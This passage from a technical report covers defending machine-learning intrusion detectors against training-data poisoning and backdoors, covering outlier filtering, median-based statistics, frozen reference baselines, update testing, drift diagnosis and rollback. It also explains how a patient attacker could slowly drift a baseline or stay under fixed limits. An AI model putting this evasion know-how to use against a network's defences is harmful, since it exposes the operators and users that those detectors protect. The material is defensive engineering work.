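3. Keep the core points and any example within ε of one, and treat the rest as outliers.
4. If the examples that remain form a single cluster, delete the outliers and train the detector. If they form several clusters, ask an expert to investigate.

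For an attack that creates a new user account, accuracy after filtering was 0.84 at every level of poisoning, compared with 0.85 for the original detector. On recordings from two database programs, filtering fully restored the original accuracy.

The test probably overstates the damage from poisoning. The dataset contained only 91 examples of the account attack. The balanced test set needed about 83 of them, and even 5% poisoning required another 37, so some examples must have served as both poison and test attacks, or appeared more than once.

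The filter's main drawback is that it removes rare harmless activity. With a minimum of 100 neighbours, 60 unusual flows from a monthly job cannot form a cluster, so the filter deletes them and the detector raises alarms every month. Lowering the minimum would keep those flows, but it would also let a smaller group of attacks form a cluster.

A slow attacker may be able to avoid the filter because DBSCAN can find clusters of any shape. A series of examples, each close to the previous ones, could gradually extend the normal cluster towards an attack. Bhargava and Clifton (2019) studied this general type of poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks against Anomaly Detection Techniques*, in which crafted benign examples cause drift until the detector accepts the real attack. Zhang and colleagues tested only one round of training, which leaves no time for this gradual drift.

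### Separating new services from backdoors

A distance filter can also confuse a new harmless service with a poisoned example, because both can look equally unfamiliar. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to distinguish the two by adding noise. A backdoored model accepts an attack only because of its trigger, so if noise damages the trigger, the model's output should change sharply. The output for a harmless example should change less.

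The researchers tested the idea on a neural network that distinguishes ordinary applications from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. They placed a trigger in 5% of the harmless training examples, without changing any labels. The models still classified 97% to 99.5% of clean test examples correctly, but attacks containing the trigger succeeded 77% to 86% of the time. To imitate drift, they left one application out of training and introduced it later.

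For each example, the researchers replaced some of the bytes that most affected the model's output with bytes from random malicious traffic. They did this 100 times for each number of bytes replaced and measured the average change in the output. When Gmail was the new application and they replaced 100 bytes, the output changed by about 225% for poisoned examples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic.

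These averages differ clearly, but individual examples are harder to separate. The best thresholds for detecting poison lay between 140% and 160%, close to the average for Gmail. A filter with such a threshold might therefore reject much of Gmail's traffic, and the detector would keep raising false alarms on it. An earlier method, DUBIOUS, did much worse with new traffic. It recognised 96% of the poisoned examples in one test, but its overall error rate was 32%, and this rose to 72% when the researchers included Gmail.

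The noise test also assumes that the model already contains the backdoor. When the first poisoned examples arrive, a clean model has not yet learned the trigger, so damaging the trigger should have no special effect. The test may therefore help to find a backdoor but probably cannot prevent one. It is safer to keep unfamiliar traffic out of training until an analyst has identified its source and the owner has confirmed its purpose. This takes longer, and it fails if the attacker's traffic comes from a service that the owner recognises.

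### Replacing averages with medians

Engineers can use statistics that a few extreme values cannot greatly change, instead of trying to find every poisoned example. Suppose a device uploads 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 MB on five days. If the last value becomes 1,000 MB, the average rises from 100 to 280 MB and the standard deviation from 1.6 to 403 MB. The median stays at 100 MB, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, stays at 1 MB.

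An attacker who supplies less than half of the values can still move a median, but only within the range of the harmless data. If an attacker supplies 15% of the values and all of them are very high, the overall median becomes the 59th percentile of the harmless values. If the harmless values follow a bell curve, the median shifts by 0.22 standard deviations, however extreme the attacker's values are. With a 40% share, it shifts by 0.97 standard deviations, and above 50% the attacker can put it almost anywhere. Robust statistics therefore cannot protect a device's own baseline if the attacker controls most of its traffic.

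Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, applied this principle to the detector for the Abilene backbone described earlier. That detector's method, PCA, looks for the directions in which traffic has the largest standard deviation, which is why strongly fluctuating traffic could tilt them. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, explains how ANTIDOTE replaces each vulnerable part:

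1. It finds the centre of the data by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements. This is a version of the median for many dimensions.
2. It searches for the direction in which the data has the largest MAD. No simple formula gives the answer, so the program tries a grid of angles and then searches more finely around the best one.
3. It removes the variation in that direction and repeats the search until it has enough patterns to describe normal traffic.
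4. It scores each measurement by the part that these patterns cannot reproduce, as the original detector does.
5. It sets the alarm threshold by fitting a Laplace distribution to the scores. This distribution allows for more extreme values than a bell curve does.

If m is the median score and β is the share of normal scores that should exceed the threshold, the threshold is

m + (MAD / ln 2) × ln(1 / 2β).

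For β = 0.1%, this threshold is the median plus about nine times the MAD. The original threshold assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, and it would have flagged too much normal traffic if used with the robust patterns.

Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as PCA. In Nelson's experiment, an attacker who knew the traffic on one link and raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the share of floods that PCA missed from 3.67% to 28%. The 2008 paper gave 24% for a similar test. ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA at any given level of poisoning. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later textbook account, adds that ANTIDOTE also had a significantly lower false positive rate when poisoned.

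Nelson also tested slow poisoning over many weeks. When the attacker increased the affected traffic by 2% a week, PCA missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. At growth rates of 5% and 15%, the share of floods ANTIDOTE missed peaked after a few weeks and then declined. As the poisoned traffic became more extreme, the detector flagged more of it and left it out of the next update.

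The multi-week tests used simulated traffic with no long-term drift. Nelson found the real six-month recording too changeable for these tests, because PCA often performed badly from one week to the next even without poisoning. The results therefore do not show how well ANTIDOTE would distinguish a slow attack from real changes in the network's traffic.

The attacks were also designed mainly against PCA. An attacker who could see all the traffic did the most damage to PCA but the least to ANTIDOTE, probably because the added traffic was optimised against PCA. Simple random additions remained equally effective against ANTIDOTE. Nelson did not establish the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE, so the halving of missed attacks may not hold against an attacker who knows it is in use.

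Medians can also increase false alarms on devices with uneven traffic. If a machine uploads 10 MB on four days a week and 500 MB on the fifth, its median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero. A tolerance based on the MAD is then also zero, so the weekly 500 MB upload triggers an alarm. Engineers can set a minimum tolerance or keep a separate baseline for each day of the week, but separate baselines are easier for an attacker to dominate.

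### Limiting the total change from a frozen reference

An attacker who gets past these defences may still move the baseline a little at each update. Limiting the size of each update does not stop this, because a rise of 2% a month compounds to 104% in three years. Operators should also limit how far the baseline can move in total from an earlier version that they keep unchanged.

In the earlier example, a device uploaded 100 MB a day, its alarm limit was 1.3 times its running average, and an attacker could train the detector in 138 days to accept uploads of 1,000 MB a day. If the average may not rise more than 50% above its reference value without approval, the attacker reaches that maximum after about 27 days, and the alarm limit cannot go above 195 MB. This restriction works even when the attacker controls all the traffic in the device's baseline, where a source cap and a median both fail.

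The same approach would have stopped all 20 exploits in Kloft and Laskov's experiment, provided that the radius stayed fixed. The nearest exploit was 0.058 radii outside the boundary, so a total limit of 0.05 radii would have been enough. But harmless drift of more than 0.05 radii would also have stopped updates to the baseline until someone had reviewed the change.

The operator must eventually approve a new reference, which gives the attacker another chance to raise the baseline. With a 50% limit, five successive approvals would let the device's average rise from 100 to 759 MB, almost enough for the 1,000 MB upload. Each review should therefore compare the new baseline with both the original baseline and the latest reference.

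The limit also has to cover changes in the traffic's spread as well as its average, because the attacker on Abilene poisoned the detector by making traffic more variable. Adding up small deviations over time, which may seem a more sensitive alternative, can produce many false alarms. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that CUSUM, one standard method of doing this, had a false positive rate above 95% without any drift. The experiment used simulated agents, whose prediction errors varied too much for the method's assumptions. The detectors it studied, which monitor prediction error, also could not detect drift that oscillated evenly around zero.

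Spelter and colleagues look for backdoors in a neural network by comparing how it and a reference model respond to changes in individual features, since the distance between the network's old and new weights is a poor indicator of whether it has gained a backdoor. The reference model learns to imitate normal behaviour from a small set of trusted data. For each feature, a program searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify most attacks as harmless. If this change or its success rate differs greatly between the two models, the feature may be part of a trigger.

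Comparing the two models matters because even a clean model can be sensitive to some features. In one test, 20 other features needed smaller changes than the poisoned one to mislead the backdoored model, but the poisoned feature ranked first when that model was compared with the reference model. It also ranked first in a test involving flow duration. In a third test, on the total time between returning packets, a different feature ranked slightly higher, so the top result may not be the trigger. A trigger that combines several features could also be harder to find by changing them one at a time.

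A frozen reference cannot reveal an attack it already contains. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* describes a detector that consults a store of example traffic, and a defence that sets its limits using a clean copy of that store. The paper acknowledges that attackers who can change everything in the store may also be able to poison the data that sets the limits. A reference therefore needs independent checks when the operator creates it and protection from changes afterwards.

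### Fixed rules and human approval

Some behaviour should raise an alarm no matter how often the detector has seen it. An operator might require an alarm whenever a workstation sends more than 5 GB outside the organisation in a day, or any machine copies the password database. Such rules have to run separately from the learned model so retraining cannot relax them.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) recommends that decision-makers set out how much risk they will tolerate, and use that to decide where to rely on machine learning and when to add safeguards that do not use it. Fixed rules are one such safeguard and limit the harm if the learned detector fails. But they cause false alarms when legitimate work exceeds a limit, and an attacker who knows the limit can stay below it. For example, an attacker who sends 4 GB a day would stay under a daily limit of 5 GB and could remove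 120 GB in a month.

Engineers can also restrict the model itself, as in the "monotonic" classifiers Hoffman describes. These learn only signs that a file is malicious and ignore signs that it is harmless, so an attacker cannot disguise malicious software by adding features of ordinary files. According to Hoffman, Microsoft's antivirus service already used three such classifiers alongside other defences, although each is less accurate than an unrestricted model. In principle, this design could also block a backdoor whose trigger is an added harmless feature, but it would not stop an attacker from poisoning the model until it gave too little weight to a real sign of attack.

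Human approval is useful for changes too large to accept automatically but too common to forbid. If 2% of 2,000 device baselines exceed their limits each month, analysts have 40 changes to review, which takes nearly seven hours at ten minutes each. If a tighter limit flagged 20% of devices, the reviews would take almost 70 hours, and hurried analysts might begin to approve everything.

The reviewer needs evidence that an attacker cannot manipulate by sending traffic. A smooth rise in uploads may look like normal growth, so the reviewer should ask the device's owner what caused it and check that the explanation matches the machine's role. An intruder can still pass this check by disguising traffic as part of a real change, such as a new backup system. The operator can reduce that risk by approving only the traffic that the change requires, rather than everything the affected machines sent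 that month.

### The accuracy-robustness trade-off

Hoffman's December 2021 paper argues that measures against deception often reduce a model's overall accuracy. A model uses any pattern that helps it predict, including unreliable ones. For example, an image classifier may recognise wolves by the snow in the background, which makes it easy to fool, but forcing it to ignore snow removes a useful clue. In intrusion detection, training a model to recognise disguised attacks may make it worse at detecting ordinary ones.

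The problem is harder when the detector keeps learning. Hoffman argues that it must adapt to new attacks and network changes without learning an attacker's deceptions, and that research often treats adapting and resisting deception as separate problems. Hoffman also acknowledges that the trade-off was still poorly understood, especially in cybersecurity, and that some newer training methods reduced accuracy less.

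ANTIDOTE gives only weak support to the general claim. Without poisoning, it performed slightly worse than PCA on average, but it was already better when the attacker increased average traffic by 5%. Even when trained on clean data, PCA was poor at detecting floods on two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, and ANTIDOTE detected them much better. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' filter lowered accuracy by only 0.01 for one attack and slightly improved it for another, possibly because the filter also removed noise.

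But even a loss of 0.01 can matter when attacks are rare. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples, it could mean the false positive rate rose by 2 percentage points, which would add 20,000 false alarms a day on the million-flow network. The voting method for cleaning a first recording also usually increased false alarms.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the study of traffic-aware calibration described earlier, protecting detectors against changes to features that a sender controls lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 points, as Hoffman would expect. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, daily retraining made detectors much better at recognising attacks altered to evade an earlier version. Both results concern evasion, so neither measures how much accuracy a detector loses by resisting poisoning.

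The detector that consults stored examples is more relevant here. Its false positive rate stayed between about 7.5% and 8.4% with or without poisoning, so the attack hardly affected false alarms. But that rate would produce at least 75,000 false alarms a day on the million-flow network, and tree-based detectors had lower rates, according to the paper. The detectors work in different ways, so the comparison does not show that the defence caused the difference in their results.

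Hoffman's concern about continual learning is more convincing than a general rule that robustness lowers accuracy. Tests on fixed datasets can measure how a defence affects accuracy, but not how long it delays learning after a legitimate change. A 30-day delay might leave accuracy on such a test unchanged and still cause 27,000 extra false alarms when a new service starts. Operators should therefore measure the detector's accuracy on stable traffic and the number of alarms it raises while adapting.

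## Testing each update and undoing a bad one

Even with limits on what a detector can learn, some updates will make it worse, either through poisoning or through an ordinary fault such as a gap in the recorded traffic. Operators should therefore keep the current detector in service until each retrained version has passed a test.

### A procedure for accepting an update

The test needs two collections of data that never enter training. One is a clean reference set of harmless local flows, taken from machines that the operator has checked. The other is a library of attacks that engineers have recorded or generated on isolated machines and can replay. They should store the original packets, because a later version of the software may compute the features differently. The operator also keeps a frozen reference model, normally the first detector that passed the test. Each update then goes through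 five steps:

1. Train the candidate while the current detector keeps running.
2. Run the candidate, the current detector and the frozen model on the reference set and the attack library.
3. Run the candidate beside the current detector on live traffic for at least a week, sending its alarms to a file. Engineers call this shadow deployment.
4. Have an analyst read a sample of the flows on which the two detectors disagree.
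5. Deploy the candidate only if it meets criteria that the operator wrote down before the test.

On the million-flow network, the criteria might be a false positive rate of at most 0.01% and a detection rate no more than 2 percentage points below the frozen model's.

In step 4, the alarms that have disappeared deserve the most attention. Retraining is usually meant to reduce false alarms, but a detector that has learned to accept an attack also raises fewer alarms. The daily alarm count looks the same in both cases, and only someone who reads the flows can tell them apart.

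An average detection rate can hide a failure to detect one type of attack. Suppose the library holds ten recordings of each of 50 types of attack. A candidate that misses all ten recordings of one type, and does as well as before on the rest, loses exactly 2 points and passes. According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025), poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard measures such as precision and the F1 score, while poisoning aimed at a few targets is "notoriously challenging to defend against". The criteria should therefore also limit the loss in detection for each type of attack. Even these limits will not expose a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the recordings, so neural networks also need a search for triggers like the one Spelter and colleagues developed.

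Testing an update before deploying it does not always help with ordinary drift. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* compared update policies on three public datasets. Checking each updated detector on a small labelled sample helped when it had learned from less data than the detector it would replace, but brought no average benefit when both had learned from the same amount. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, deploying every update never did worse than never updating. These experiments did not include poisoning, which is the main reason to test updates.

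They also show that a good update can fail for avoidable reasons. Training the candidate on 2,000 examples per class instead of 512 raised balanced accuracy after updating by 0.38 to 1.67 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless traffic accepted. Most of the gain came from fewer false positives. If all of it did, the million-flow network would have 7,600 to 33,400 fewer false alarms a day. Candidates also did worse when they had to reuse the old detector's feature scaling. Engineers should rule out both causes before blaming the new traffic.

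### Why last week's detector is a poor yardstick

Suppose an operator updates a detector every week and rejects any update that lowers the detection rate by more than 2 percentage points. Each update lowers it by 1 point.

| Week | Detection rate | Loss since the previous week | Loss since the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | – | – |
| 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 93% | 1 point | 2 points |
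| 3 | 92% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 12 | 83% | 1 point | 12 points |

If the operator compares each candidate with the previous week's detector, every update passes and the detector loses 12 points in 12 weeks. Applying the same limit to the total loss since the first model would reject the third update. False alarms can accumulate in the same way. If a rule lets them grow by 10% a week, 100 a day can become 314 a day in 12 weeks.

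Comparing each model with the previous week's is still useful for finding sudden faults. But when the week-three model fails the comparison with the first model, the operator has to examine the data behind all three updates, because each contributed equally to the loss.

### An experiment with explicit promotion criteria

In 2026, Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues tested a system that retrains a detector on attacks that have evaded it (*Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*). A simulated attacker uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to alter the features of malicious flows until the detector accepts them. It has ten attempts per flow and sees the detector's exact score after each one, which a real attacker usually could not see.

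The system labels the disguised attacks that evaded the detector as malicious, mixes them with the original training data and a sample of harmless flows, and trains the detector further on the mix. It then tests the updated detector on ordinary validation data and on a separate set of disguised attacks. The updated detector replaces the current one only if its F1 score rises and its false positive rate stays within a set limit.

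Before retraining, all three of the main detectors tested had an F1 score of zero on disguised attacks. After retraining, the neural network scored 0.9997 on the ordinary test set, where it had scored 0.9999 before the attack. The researchers describe the 0.9997 as a recovery, but it is not comparable with the zero, which was measured on disguised attacks.

A second round gives better evidence. The researchers trained a new attacker against the retrained network, and the network's F1 score on disguised attacks fell to 0.31. The attacker also needed 1,200 training episodes instead of 500. Retraining had helped, but a score of 0.31 means the network caught only about 18% of the disguised attacks, assuming nearly all its alarms were correct.

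The experiment also gives a small example of how losses could build up with weekly retraining. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the CICIDS2017 dataset, the neural network's F1 score was 0.9821 before the attack and 0.9784 after retraining, and the other two detectors lost about as much. A single loss of 0.4 points hardly matters, but 12 of them would add up to more than 4 points.

One cycle took about 22 minutes and used 0.142 kWh. The second took 18% longer. These figures include training the simulated attacker, which can take much longer. In another test in the same paper, runs with the same type of attacker took 5 to 23 hours. Analysts' time could cost more than computing. The system can use an anomaly detector to choose which flows to learn from, and the best one tested flagged 4% of harmless traffic. Ioannou and colleagues calculate that this would produce about 40,000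 false alerts on a network with a million harmless flows a day.

They also warn of "poisoning by omission", in which this filter misses so many disguised attacks that the detector cannot learn from them. With two filters that found only about 60% of one attacker's flows, the average F1 score after retraining fell by 0.20. Poisoning by omission is a doubtful explanation for this fall, because one of the same filters also found about 60% of the flows from the three other attackers without a similar loss. The falls in F1 and accuracy are almost exactly what would result if one classifier in five missed every attack and the others were unaffected. A failed training run may therefore be the cause, and a working promotion rule should have kept that classifier out of service.

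The experiment does not show how many poisoned updates such a rule would stop, because the simulated attacker tries to evade the detector rather than poison it. Ioannou and colleagues add that a real deployment would also need shadow running, staged release and a way to roll back updates.

### Keeping the tests current without importing poison

A fixed set of tests also goes out of date. A reference set recorded before an organisation adopted video calls does not show whether a candidate treats them as normal. An old attack library lacks the latest attacks, so a detector can score well on it and still miss them. A good update may even fail an outdated test, because learning a real change in the network can lower accuracy on traffic that no longer exists.

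The safest way to extend the reference set is to set up a clean machine, have a few employees use the new service on it, and record the flows. An intruder elsewhere on the network has little influence over that recording. A few employees will not use the service in every normal way, so the operator can add flows from other devices after checking those devices and holding the data back for some weeks.

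New attacks for the test library can come from incident investigations, staged break-ins and traffic generators. The detector's own alarms should not be the only source, because they miss any attack it already accepts as normal. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide from an open-source detection project, recommends regularly injecting simulated attacks and adding those the detector catches to its training data. Attacks used in training are no longer a fair test, so engineers need separate recordings for the library.

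Engineers should add new tests to the old ones instead of replacing them, and run the frozen model on the new tests too. Suppose the detector catches 95% of 500 old recordings and none of 25 new ones. Its overall detection rate drops to 90.5%, which would look like a serious loss compared with last year's 95%, even though the detector has not changed. Running the frozen model on the same 525 recordings would show whether detection had actually become worse.

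The frozen model eventually needs replacing too. As with the limits on total change, the operator should keep the old model after approving a new one and keep running both on the attack library. The operator should remove old reference flows from the test only for a documented reason, such as the closure of the service that produced them.

### Telling drift from poisoning

When a candidate fails, or the baseline has moved further than expected, the operator has to find out why. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack.

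The rule fits some known cases. NIST's list of real incidents includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016. But the rule is a poor guide for a network baseline. It would have misjudged both the simulated attacker on the Abilene backbone, who raised traffic by only 5% a week, and the harmless system update that caused a sudden surge of false alarms in the power-grid trial.

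Abstractions Lab suggests alerting automatically when a key feature shifts by more than 20%, and freezing updates while analysts investigate unusual drift. A feature growing by 5% a week would trigger the alert in the fourth week if the operator compared it with a fixed reference, but never if the operator compared it with the previous week. The change in traffic over the summer holidays on the Czech academic network would also trigger it, so analysts would still have to determine whether the cause was malicious.

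Investigators should look first for a known cause. If uploads began to rise on the day the organisation introduced a new backup system, and only on the machines that use it, drift is the more likely explanation. Investigators should be more suspicious of a rise that no owner can explain.

They can also check how many devices produced the change by recomputing the baseline without each device in turn. If removing two workstations out of 2,000 reverses most of the change, those two need inspection. A change produced by a few devices can still be harmless, since a single busy machine can dominate a subnet's traffic.

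The direction of the change is informative too. For a detector based on an average, let Δ be the shift of the baseline since the frozen reference and **a** a vector of length 1 that points from the old baseline towards a known attack. The quantity

Δ · **a** / ‖Δ‖

is 1 if the baseline has moved straight towards the attack and 0 if it has moved sideways. With 40 independent, equally variable features, a random shift typically gives a value within about 0.16 of zero. But among 500 unrelated attacks, the highest value would reach about 0.45 by chance alone. A value of 0.9 would therefore be alarming, while 0.4 would mean little. Real features depend on each other, so operators should calculate the same figure for past changes that they know were harmless. With a neural network, they can check whether the scores of one type of attack have fallen much more than the rest.

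In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, Bhargava (2019) used drift as evidence of an attack. She first estimated how many poisoned examples an attacker would need against three anomaly detectors: DBSCAN, a one-class support vector machine, and local outlier factor, which compares how crowded an example's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. She checked the estimates on standard test datasets, then built a defence that looks for the drift such examples cause. The defence could detect the attacks, but it made the anomaly detectors perform worse. This is probably because harmless changes also cause drift, so a defence that reacts to drift will sometimes keep the detector from learning them.

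Her estimates could also help with acceptance tests. If an attack would need about 5,000 poisoned flows and an update contains only 50 that nobody can explain, that update alone is unlikely to have hidden the attack. The operator would have to add up the unexplained flows across updates, because a patient attacker could spread the 5,000 over many updates.

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* points out that a detector's boundary can become wrong even when the distribution of traffic stays the same. For example, if an organisation bans a remote-access tool that its administrators used every day, the same connections become a sign of intrusion. Drift detectors may also be open to attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers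 work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them, so testing the classifier alone gives little indication of how well the two together would withstand an attack.

Even together, these signs may not be conclusive. A new backup server sends large amounts of data from one machine, and so does a thief who has taken over that server. In both cases, the cause is known, the change comes from one device, and the baseline moves towards the pattern of data theft. Only inspecting the server and checking where it sends the data can distinguish the two.

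When poisoning is rare, most unexplained shifts that show a warning sign can still be harmless. If poisoning causes 1% of unexplained shifts, and the sign appears in 80% of those but also in 10% of the harmless ones, a shift with the sign has only about a 7% chance of being poisoning. That is high enough to justify keeping the data out of training and inspecting the devices, but too low to declare an incident.

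### Rolling back to a clean version

To undo a bad update, the operator needs a complete copy of each earlier version. Each copy should include the model, its threshold and feature scaling, a list of the training data, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. Restoring an old model but keeping a threshold that the attacker has influenced would undo only part of the damage.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend recording the origin of training data in a cryptographically signed, append-only log, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. If the signature check fails at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. They also call for new verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. These measures stop an intruder from rewriting stored flows or labels, as in the replay-store attack described earlier. They do not stop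 slow poisoning, because the intruder's flows are real traffic and the signature only proves that nobody has changed a flow since the sensor recorded it.

After an intrusion, the operator should restore the latest version trained entirely on data from before it began, which may be much older than the last version that passed its tests. Suppose a detector retrains on the first of each month, using the previous 30 days of data. On 1 June, investigators find an intruder on a file server, and the earliest trace dates from 10 March. The April, May and June versions have all learned from the intruder's activity, so the operator should restore the 1 March version. If the operator had held new data back for 30 days before training on it, the April version would have used nothing later than 2 March and would also be safe.

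Investigators seldom find an intruder's first action, so it is sensible to go back one more version if the evidence is thin. If the intruder may have arrived before the first baseline was recorded, no stored version is safe, and the operator has to record a new baseline after removing the intruder.

Before retraining, engineers should remove all traffic from the compromised server since the earliest date they suspect it was compromised. This traffic may be in the training data, the data that sets the threshold, the replay store and the reference set. They should also remove any labels that the detector assigned by itself during that period. They should keep the removed data in a separate archive, because investigators will need it as evidence.

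An operator may know that a detector treats an attack as normal but not know which device's traffic caused the error. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces a successful attack back to the training examples responsible. A cruder method is to retrain the detector without one group of devices at a time until it detects the attack again. With 2,000 devices in 40 groups of 50, finding a single source takes at most 40 retrainings to identify the group and 50 more to identify the device. This method can fail if several groups each contain enough poisoned data to hide the attack.

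Spelter and colleagues propose two ways to repair a neural network that has a backdoor. Engineers can delete or correct the training examples that match the suspected trigger and train a new model. If they no longer have the data, they can find the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger and set their weights to zero, one neuron at a time, until the trigger rarely works. They then train the model briefly on clean data not used in its earlier training. The second repair removes only the trigger the engineers have found, so restoring a clean version of the model is safer when one exists.

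The restored detector will be out of date, so it will again raise false alarms on newer services. The operator may need narrow, temporary exceptions for those services. Automatic updates and threshold changes should stop until the investigation ends. Fixed rules and signatures should stay on throughout.

The suspect version is still useful if it runs in the background without controlling any alarms, because flows that it accepts but the restored version flags may show what the attacker was trying to hide. Engineers can also run the restored version on the stored flows from 10 March onwards. On the million-flow network, that is 83 million flows, so a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 8,300 false alarms. Analysts can start with the alarms that involve the file server and that the suspect version did not raise.
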